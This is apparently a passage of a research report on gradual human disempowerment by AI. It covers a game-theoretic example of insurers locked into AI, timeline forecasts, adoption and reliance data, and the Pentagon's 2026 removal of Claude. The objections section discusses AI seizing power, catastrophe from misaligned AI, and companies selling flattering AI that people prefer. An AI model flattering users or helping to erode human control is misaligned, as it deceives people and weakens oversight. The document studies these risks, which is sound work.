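Suppose, with invented numbers, that two insurers, A and B, use AI to handle claims. If neither did, each would earn £10 million a year. An insurer with AI takes £5 million of yearly profit from a rival without it. Each insurer that relies on AI also loses an average of £3 million a year to failures it no longer has the staff to handle. If both use AI, neither takes profit from the other, and competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. The table gives yearly profits in millions of pounds.

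| | B gives up AI | B keeps AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives up AI** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 12 |
| **A keeps AI** | A earns 12, B earns 5 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If B keeps AI, A earns £7 million by keeping it and £5 million by giving it up. If B gives it up, A earns £12 million by keeping it and £10 million by giving it up too. A is £2 million better off with AI in both cases, and so is B, so both keep it and earn £7 million each. They would each earn £10 million if both gave it up. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if both boards understand the danger and want the industry to withdraw, neither will go first.

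Now suppose a regulator fines any insurer that uses AI for claims £3 million a year. If its rival stops using AI, an insurer that keeps it earns £9 million instead of £12 million, less than the £10 million it would earn by stopping too. If its rival keeps AI, the insurer earns £4 million by keeping it and £5 million by stopping. Each insurer now does better without AI whatever the other does, so both stop, earn £10 million each and pay no fine. Any fine above £2 million would be enough. Boards that would never stop alone could sensibly ask for such a rule.

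The result depends on who bears the harm. If customers suffered most of it and each insurer bore only £0.5 million, the fine would have to exceed £4.5 million, and the insurers would gain too little from joint withdrawal to have much reason to support it. The result also depends on the rule applying to every competitor. A foreign insurer outside the regulator's control could take customers from both insurers, and the two countries' governments would then face the same choice the insurers had faced. Kulveit and colleagues expect this problem to arise between states. If some countries forgo the economic benefits of AI, the strongest economies may be those whose people have lost the most influence.

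The table also assumes that giving up AI costs nothing, which is true only while the insurers keep their fallback capacity. If rehiring and retraining instead cost each of them £4 million in every year they plan for, joint withdrawal would leave each with 6, less than the 7 it earns now, and neither board would still want the rule. A binding rule can get the insurers to act together, but it doesn't reduce the cost of returning to human work. If the regulator waits until the clerks have gone, it will therefore have to impose a loss on insurers that would have gained from the same rule earlier.

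*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a critic of the paper, argues that cooperation can be stable because the few states and AI companies that lead the field deal with each other repeatedly. For example, suppose the insurers agree, without a regulator, to stop using AI, and each will go back to it for good if the other cheats. The cheat gains £2 million in the first year and loses £3 million in every later year. Cheating does not pay for an insurer that values £1 next year at 40p or more today, and most firms value it far more highly than that.

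Repetition can deter cheating only if the honest insurer notices the cheating and survives it. GideonF treats the situation as a single round because an organisation might wait for everyone else to switch off their AI, use its own to drive them out of business, and only then switch it off. The critic's argument also fits AI companies better than the far more numerous businesses that use their products. The critic concedes that verification could fail even among states, because one country's AI could not verify another's without inspecting its code and training data, and neither government would allow that for fear of losing its lead.

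### What the forecasts of speed measure

How soon any of this might happen depends partly on how fast AI improves. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster in the group, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a later update, the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines again. It also stated that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so they make no allowance for a government slowing development.

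The group's simplest method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the group assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

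The current uplift is very uncertain. A study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4. With the other two values unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives an estimate of 33 months, and a starting uplift of 4 gives 13 months. Doubling Kokotajlo's doubling time to ten months raises his estimate from 21 months to 42. His evidence for the doubling time comes largely from surveys at one company, whose employees he thinks probably overestimate how much AI helps them. He lengthened the doubling time in deference to his colleagues' impressions. One colleague put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

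The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives much later dates for a much larger milestone. The institute asked a standing panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, defining it as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction). Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median forecast for the chance of that was 80%. Taken at face value, the experts' two figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

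The two groups seem to disagree, although a person could accept both 2028 for the coder and 2050 for AGI, since the first date concerns one occupation at one kind of company. One AI Futures forecaster thinks it quite unlikely that more than five years would separate an automated coder from AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, allowing for AI's help in designing and making hardware.

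That gap could be short if AI sped up its own development. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Better AI helps to find more efficient algorithms, and these in turn produce better AI. The strength of this loop is the product of three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability

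The second and third are elasticities, meaning the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The first compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort, and allows for discoveries becoming harder as the easy ones run out. Progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1, and slows if it is below 1 unless people add resources.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if one more point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think it has been rising. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, the same kind of evidence that AI Futures uses, so the two results are not independent.

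Even above the threshold, acceleration might be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two steps of equal cost and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's cost almost to zero reduces the total by only about half, and further progress then depends on improving the other step.

### From capability to reliance

All three forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. The automated coder comes closest to being about reliance, since it is defined by what a company would rather lose. A company at that point would choose not to give up AI for coding. But that company builds AI, and its preference shows little about whether an insurer could manage without its claims system.

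According to Aigazine, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts also expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from 4.1%. But hours of use are a poor measure of reliance, as the example of the shop's card reader showed.

Greater AI capability does not by itself make people rely on AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow diffusion could keep people doing research even after AI could do it as well and as cheaply. They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, but improves little at other valuable work. In that case, an AI laboratory might change dramatically without any change in the insurer's claims department.

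An organisation can also come to rely on a mediocre AI system if it gives the system a task on which everything else depends and lays off the people who used to do it. Capability matters mainly because it increases what an organisation loses by stopping while its rivals continue. If better AI let an insurer take £8 million from its rival instead of £5 million, the fine needed to make both insurers stop using AI would rise from just over £2 million to just over £5 million.

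Even if AGI does not arrive until 2050, firms could be locked in to AI, unable to give it up, long before then. Permanent disempowerment is a stronger forecast and requires much more capable AI, because people keep some bargaining power while an economy needs them for essential work. The institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical occupations, so an economy with AGI by that definition might still depend on electricians to maintain the grid.

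### Objections and replies

The critic who stressed repeated dealings would leave most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, because a gradual process gives people time to study it as it happens and to use AI to help them respond. People would also have a strong reason to stop the process if they were all losing power. If an AI system or a small group with AI seized power, however, people might notice only when it was too late, so those risks need attention in advance. The critic guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though AI does what they intend is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power in a few hands or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

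Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They doubt that people will coordinate even if they notice, because companies that profit from AI will use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion. The two insurers had noticed the problem and had a reason to solve it, but could not do so without a rule. People will also have the strongest reasons to act when they have lost the most, which is when they have the least power to act. Responding early would take less effort, but the harm would then be small and easy to dispute, as Collingridge's dilemma implies.

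Truthful AI advisers might help by warning leaders in time. One reply to the critic is to ask why political leaders regularly choose bad advisers now. The critic also describes a future in which companies sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, so few people hear the warning and the rest take it as an attack. The critic finds this story more convincing than expected, but doubts that markets would reward dishonesty so consistently, since users can check many of an AI system's answers.

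A second disagreement is about ownership. The critic argues that people who no longer earn wages could still own shares, and that governments could tax the earnings of AI systems and distribute the money. A few people would become extremely powerful, on this argument, but humanity as a whole would not lose control. One reply is that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. Workers who lose their savings can earn more, but in an economy without wages everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if she loses her pension. Another reply is that even if a few people kept control, most people would lose their say over whether to withdraw AI, and the owners who still had a say would be the people who profited most from keeping it.

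One of Kulveit's group replied that formal authority can survive long after real power has gone. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has little say in how much it collects or how it spends the money. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers gently. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. The history is therefore at least as good an example of a violent loss of power as of a gradual one. Company directors could still plausibly end up in the king's position, keeping the legal right to switch off an AI system that runs their company but unable to exercise that right because nobody else could do the work.

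The critic also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. On this view, people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, a well-behaved AI system might govern better, and insisting on human control would then be like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. Kulveit's group asked in return whom such a system would obey. If government AI served the state as an institution, officials would merely approve what it proposed, and if it served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship. Even if a handover were wise, that would not mean it should be irreversible. People might be wrong to believe the system was well behaved, and being able to withdraw it would protect them if they were. But somebody must keep paying for fallback capacity, and the surer people are of the system, the less they will want to pay.

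Davidmanheim's comment on GideonF's post challenges the idea that people have much control to lose. He writes that a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy cannot reliably make a company close a data centre and stop running an AI model, because laws and procedures protect the company, and that even a large majority could not do it quickly. He also argues that wealth and power were already concentrated and that AI had little to do with it. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, disagreed about AI's role, pointing to the previous couple of years and to older technologies that process information and model people, such as those used in marketing. Krueger does regard disempowerment as more or less a continuation of existing trends, whereas his co-author David Duvenaud would stress that things change once people become redundant.

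Davidmanheim's point weakens the claim that AI would cause the loss of control, but it makes withdrawal by public decision look harder. The legal protections he describes were in place before most companies relied on AI. A legislature can change them, but it would have to do so over the objections of the companies that depend on the data centre and of their employees and customers.

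## How widely and how deeply AI was used by late 2026

The more organisations already rely on AI, the harder it would be to withdraw now. Published figures variously measure how many people or firms use AI, how much of their work it does, and whether they could still do the work without it. Only the last of these is reliance, and surveys seldom cover it. An insurer whose clerks draft letters with a chatbot is counted as a user in the same way as one whose AI system settles every claim, although only the first could stop using AI tomorrow without much trouble.

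### How many use it

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. In November 2025 it widened the question from use "in producing goods or services" to use "in any business function", which includes bookkeeping and marketing. According to EIG, an American think tank, 10% of firms said yes to the narrow question in September 2025 and 17.3% to the broad one in November, so most of the increase came from the new wording. On the broad question, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 19.8% for early May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October.

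That is a rise of 7.3 percentage points in under eleven months, or about 8 points a year. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029. The same straight-line projection made in May would have given a date of late 2031. A projection based on the old question, which started at 4.6% in early 2024, would have given about 2038.

A straight-line projection of AI adoption can underestimate growth because adoption often speeds up after a slow start. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used Census figures released in November 2025 to describe business adoption as flat, with a sharp fall at the largest companies. Later figures don't support the idea that adoption had reached a ceiling. In May, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, and by October the average over six surveys was 40.7% (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).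 A straight-line projection can also overestimate growth, because it has no upper limit and some firms may never want AI. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, and fewer than a fifth of those firms used AI in May.

AI use by half of all firms is a strange milestone, because companies with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce. Most people could therefore work for an employer that uses AI long before most employers use it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares several measures from the end of 2025.

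| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Workers who used it every day in the previous week | 12% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |

Allen attributes the differences mainly to the unit each survey counts, since large firms employ the most people and adopt AI first. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's survey answers by employment and still gets only 32%. Weighting therefore accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between the first row and the last, so Allen's other explanations probably matter more than he allows. Firms may take the Census question to mean substantial use, and the senior executives behind the 78% may feel pressure to say their company uses AI.

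Some surveys of small businesses give much higher figures. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of the former participants in its small-business programme used AI in August 2026, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), but people who have taken a bank's business course are not typical small-business owners.

### How much of the work it does

Measures of how heavily AI was used are much lower than adoption rates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI but that the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives predicted that it would cut employment by an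 average of 0.7% over the next three.

In the Census Bureau's working paper, 57% of American firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI. Job cuts were more common at firms that had put AI into many functions and invested in changing their operations. Once the researchers allowed for those two factors, workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts. This is a correlation, but it fits the history of factory electrification, in which owners could easily go back until they rebuilt the factory. A firm that reorganises around AI may no longer have enough staff to work without it, while one that only gives its employees a chatbot at least keeps its staff numbers.

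Large companies are expanding their use of AI fastest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people, more than a third of them top executives. Among respondents at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, or using them beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the figure stayed at about 22%. Across companies of all sizes, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to earnings, about the same share as the year before.

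A company that earns no more with AI could still lose money by giving it up if its competitors keep using it, as was true of both insurers in the earlier example. The flat earnings figure therefore doesn't show that most companies could give up AI at little cost. The employment figures are better evidence that companies can still stop using AI, because they suggest that most firms have kept the people who did the work before.

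About a fifth of respondents to McKinsey's survey also said that operating costs, including the fees for running AI models, had limited their organisation's use of AI. This is a small sign of flexibility, because organisations that limit AI to save money can evidently do some of their work without it. However, they probably cut the least valuable uses first.

Small firms mostly use AI as an assistant. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a survey for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation in which only 6% of the workers who used AI automated whole workflows with little human involvement. Among the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey, 18% said they had fully integrated AI into their core operations, and 84% had neither added nor cut staff because of it.

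The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, came closer to asking about reliance. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reprints its findings that 78% of the small businesses that used AI said limiting their access to it would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits. The Chamber has an interest in such answers because it speaks for businesses that AI laws would affect. A bakery that would grow more slowly without AI can also still bake bread, and the answers don't show how many firms would have to stop doing something altogether.

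### Software, where AI does most of the writing

Programmers have gone further than most workers in using AI. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what AI lets developers do, one participant said, "I could do everything I currently do without AI", though it would take longer. Taken literally, this means the participant uses AI without relying on it. But being able to do the work more slowly is enough only if customers and managers will wait. Another participant finished a 90-page document in two days with AI instead of two weeks. If an employer comes to expect that pace, it would need about five people to produce the same documents on time without AI.

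The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer gave the engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests each of them completed. A pull request is a package of code changes that a developer submits for others to check before it becomes part of the product. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and its monthly bill for the main one rose from $42 to $856 per developer.

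The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use. Their cautious estimate is that AI had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 by April 2026. The study was not a randomized experiment, and two other statistical methods gave smaller and less certain effects. He and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was unusually keen on AI and had plenty of new code to work on. The gain in code begun before 2022 was 12% and might have been due to chance.

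By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. Its developers may still have been able to write code without it. If they had gone back to their old pace, output per developer would have fallen by half, or by about a third on the cautious estimate. A software company can tolerate that drop more easily than an insurer can tolerate unpaid claims, because many new features can wait.

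Using AI to write code also led the company to use it for review. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company closed the gap mainly with AI reviewers, which checked 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%. The share reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

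Withdrawing AI from both writing and reviewing code might be easier than withdrawing it from review alone. If each developer went back to the old pace, the company would produce about 1.5 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, because it had more developers, but it would also have 1.5 times as many reviewers. People could then review nearly everything again. Code already in the product would be a harder problem. By these figures, each developer was submitting about 14 pull requests a month that no colleague reviewed, compared with about two before. People maintaining the product without AI would first have to read code that perhaps nobody had studied closely. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but their measures would not detect code that works but that nobody understands.

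A wider study suggests that much of the extra code never reaches customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, which are packaged versions for users. More new apps appeared in most of the app stores they examined, but total use of newly launched apps did not rise.

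Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages that still need people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value this low means that extra code achieves little unless people also review and release more. They warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI and that their estimates may not hold elsewhere.

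The same figures give a rough estimate of the effect of withdrawing AI. If developers lost exactly what they had gained, commits would fall by 64% and releases by 23%, so judging by the amount of code would greatly overstate what users would lose. This estimate assumes that developers have kept their skills.

Human bottlenecks also help preserve the ability to work without AI, since a person who has to approve each release must know something about the product. But bottlenecks cost money, and the company that wanted to double its output partly removed one by letting AI review code written by AI. Other companies have the same incentive to automate, and it is strongest at the slow stages that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to delay the spread of AI.

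Coding agents can also make organisations outside the software industry more reliant on AI. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a piece of software because it could build its own with these agents. Respondents in healthcare gave this answer almost as often as those at technology companies. A hospital that buys software can call the supplier's engineers when it breaks, but a hospital that built its software with an agent and has few programmers may need an agent to repair it.

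### Radiology, where AI spread and the specialists stayed

When Geoffrey Hinton made his forecast about radiologists in 2016, he also said that people should stop training them. Stopping would have been the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues fear, but American hospitals did not follow his advice. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* (2026) reports that the number of training positions grew by about a third between 2010 and 2025, to 1,449. The number of practising radiologists rose by about 12% between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, only just outpacing population growth. Both periods begin well before Hinton's forecast, so the figures can't isolate its effect, but they make a collapse in training unlikely.

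American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, and demand for them was still growing, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

A hospital can use AI heavily while employing more radiologists. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models by June 2025, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his forecast. This growth doesn't show what happened across the country, because a leading hospital can hire specialists away from others.

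How much work these models save is uncertain. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), the radiologist Andrew Moriarity says that early self-driving cars needed twice as many people as ordinary ones, and he thinks healthcare AI is still near that stage. If checking a tool's output takes as much work as the tool saves, a hospital could switch it off and lose little.

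Radiology therefore looks like a case of wide use with little reliance, but a staff shortage could change that. Suppose AI came to do a tenth of the work of American radiologists. Replacing it would take about 3,800 more radiologists, and training them at 1,449 a year would take more than two and a half years even if nobody retired in the meantime. Hospitals would face long queues if they withdrew the system, even though they had dismissed nobody, because all their radiologists were already busy. AI can thus become hard to give up in a short-staffed profession just by absorbing growth in demand.

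National totals can also hide shortages in particular specialties. The number of American paediatric radiologists fell from 2,190 in 2016 to 2,032 in 2023 while the profession as a whole grew, according to the American College of Radiology. A children's hospital might therefore struggle to find anyone to fall back on.

### Use and reliance by sector

In May 2026, 39.7% of American firms in the information sector, which includes software publishers, used AI, as did 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. Adoption is uneven, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but whether it is slow depends on which firms one considers. Three quarters of American firms reported no use of AI in early October 2026, while at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests written by AI had risen from a small fraction to about 90% within ten months of the company setting its target.

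The best evidence of reliance comes from software, because researchers there used records of what people produced. But the studies measured what developers gained when AI arrived, and developers who lost it might not return to exactly where they started.

Firms in finance and insurance use AI far more than the average firm, but the Census figures don't measure how much they rely on it. The Census Bureau counts a bank that has given its credit analysts a chatbot the same way as one that has replaced its analysts with AI. In health care and social assistance, the share of businesses using AI rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026. That share includes both clinics that draft letters with AI and hospitals that use it to decide which scans a doctor sees first. To tell such users apart, the Bureau would have to ask how long each could carry on if the system stopped, and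 who would do the work.

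## How the Pentagon removed Claude in 2026

On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. The department had to find out how long that would take and what would do the work instead. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces used Claude in the war. On 5 October the department said it had stopped using Claude.

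### What Claude did for the military

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks, according to Reuters in Air Force Times. In early March 2026, no other company had a model on those networks, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

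Much of Claude's work went through the Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for organising intelligence, which the technology company Palantir operates. According to the BBC's account in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, analysts used Maven to find and organise material such as satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models then processed the data for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

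A source told CBS News that Claude was mainly used to sift and summarise intelligence reports faster than a human analyst could. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral who now works at a think tank, said that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. He said AI was doing work that used to take days, though a human was still in the loop. He was describing AI in general, so his figures don't show how much of this pace depended on Claude.

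Many staff also wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Maven contained prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with it. Developers had used Claude to make AI agents that searched large amounts of data. Anyone who removed the model would have to replace or rebuild all of this as well.

### The dispute and the order

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such wording, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion.

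The Pentagon held that existing rules already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic. It also argued that "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapons" have many grey areas, and that it could not settle individual cases with a private company, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026).

On 27 February President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and announced a six-month phase-out, as WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

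Accounts date the designation anywhere from 27 February to 5 March because it took several steps. Hegseth announced it on 27 February and made the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March, and the Pentagon confirmed this the next day in a statement that Fortune (2026) published.

On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Her memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and contractors had to stop using the products in their work for the department. Only Davies could grant an exemption. Applicants had to show that the activity was critical to a mission, that it directly supported national security operations and that no viable alternative existed. They also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

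### The work of removal

The department needed to know where Claude was in use. It ordered contractors, including the major defence firms, to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic's products and to begin phasing them out. Some may have had to ask their own suppliers, since a firm that buys software does not always know which AI model that software uses.

The Pentagon also needed a replacement that could run on classified networks. OpenAI announced a deal with the department soon after the talks with Anthropic failed, but the department still had to put OpenAI's models into service. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon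 Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that exchanging the models was simple, but the magazine considered it much harder to rework everything people had built around Claude. Prompts that produce a usable summary from one model may produce a poor one from another, so developers have to test their prompts and often rewrite them. A person familiar with Maven told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

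The rebuilt systems then needed new approval for military use. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. He expected substantial costs and lost productivity but gave no figures for either.

Finally, people had to learn different tools. One IT contractor said the department's career IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

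### Compliance and delay

Some organisations moved quickly. Capital Brief reported within days that defence technology companies were replacing Claude with other services. An investor said that most of the companies he backed had large defence contracts and so interpreted the requirements very strictly. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, report that Colonel Arlon Smith of the US Marine Corps said on 20 March that the Corps would not be using Claude in Maven. His wording does not make clear whether the marines gave up a tool they depended on or dropped a plan to use one.

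Most federal agencies had to stop using Claude immediately (Werner, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Anthropic Ties Over Dispute on Military Use*). The government evidently believed that they could do without it overnight, while the military needed six months. However, the order is weak evidence that every agency stopped at once. The chief information officer of one federal agency, which Reuters did not name, planned to delay the phase-out in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle before the six months were up.

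A technologist at the Pentagon said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. Another official called the change wasteful but said colleagues were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it. Contractors and officials were unsure whether to commit to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly.

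Waiting made sense for each individual office, but if many waited, the department would miss its deadline. An office that rebuilt its workflows in April would have wasted the money if the two sides had settled in May, while an office that waited risked only a rushed move later. A settlement remained plausible throughout. In early September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had to reaffirm the ban after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Trump met Amodei twice in the week before the department said it had stopped using Claude, and praised him in front of reporters. An order to withdraw a popular system is harder to enforce if the people carrying it out expect their superiors to cancel it.

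### How long it took

| Date in 2026 | Days since 27 February | State of the removal |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | 18 | Bloomberg reports Stanley's estimate of more than a month just to start |
| 8 June | 101 | Tech Times reports that the department is still testing replacements |
| 27 August | 181 | Hegseth's six months run out |
| 2 September | 187 | Davies's 180 days run out |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael says that about 90% of the work has moved |
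| 5 October | 220 | The department says that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Michael gave reporters the September figure, which appears in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), and expected to finish by the end of the month. If the department had moved 90% of the work at a steady rate since Davies's memo, the last 10% would have taken another three weeks, until about 1 October, which is consistent with his forecast. But the work left until last is often the hardest to move, and Michael did not explain what he was counting.

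The department missed both deadlines by about five weeks but finished much sooner than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had estimated. He may have been too pessimistic, or the department may have shortened its approval process. His estimate was also for replacing one system with another, whereas the military kept Maven and changed the model inside it.

People disagree about when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources described Claude as embedded in Maven and said the department was still using Claude in the week before 5 October for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if Palantir had changed the model for most of Maven while some users kept their old workflows, but that is a guess. Michael had an interest in reporting progress, and the BBC's sources included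 former officials and contractors, who may have known only part of the system.

The department made its October statement when the BBC asked about continuing use, and it gave the same sentence to MeriTalk for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Michael was more guarded on 20 November, when CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he replied that the Pentagon was not using it for "war activities", for the supply chain or for the things Anthropic refused to do, which leaves room for other uses.

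One of the BBC's sources said staff had also kept using Anthropic's Mythos models throughout the dispute. In May Michael had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, because it was particularly good at finding and repairing weaknesses in software. Seven months is therefore best treated as the minimum time the department would have needed to remove everything.

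Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took the delay as evidence that such systems are "not just plug and play". Her view is reasonable, since the Pentagon had a direct order, a deadline and several willing suppliers, and still needed more than half a year.

### The lawsuits

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had designated the company under two different laws. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend one of the designations while it considered the case. The judges thought the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war outweighed the possible financial harm to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

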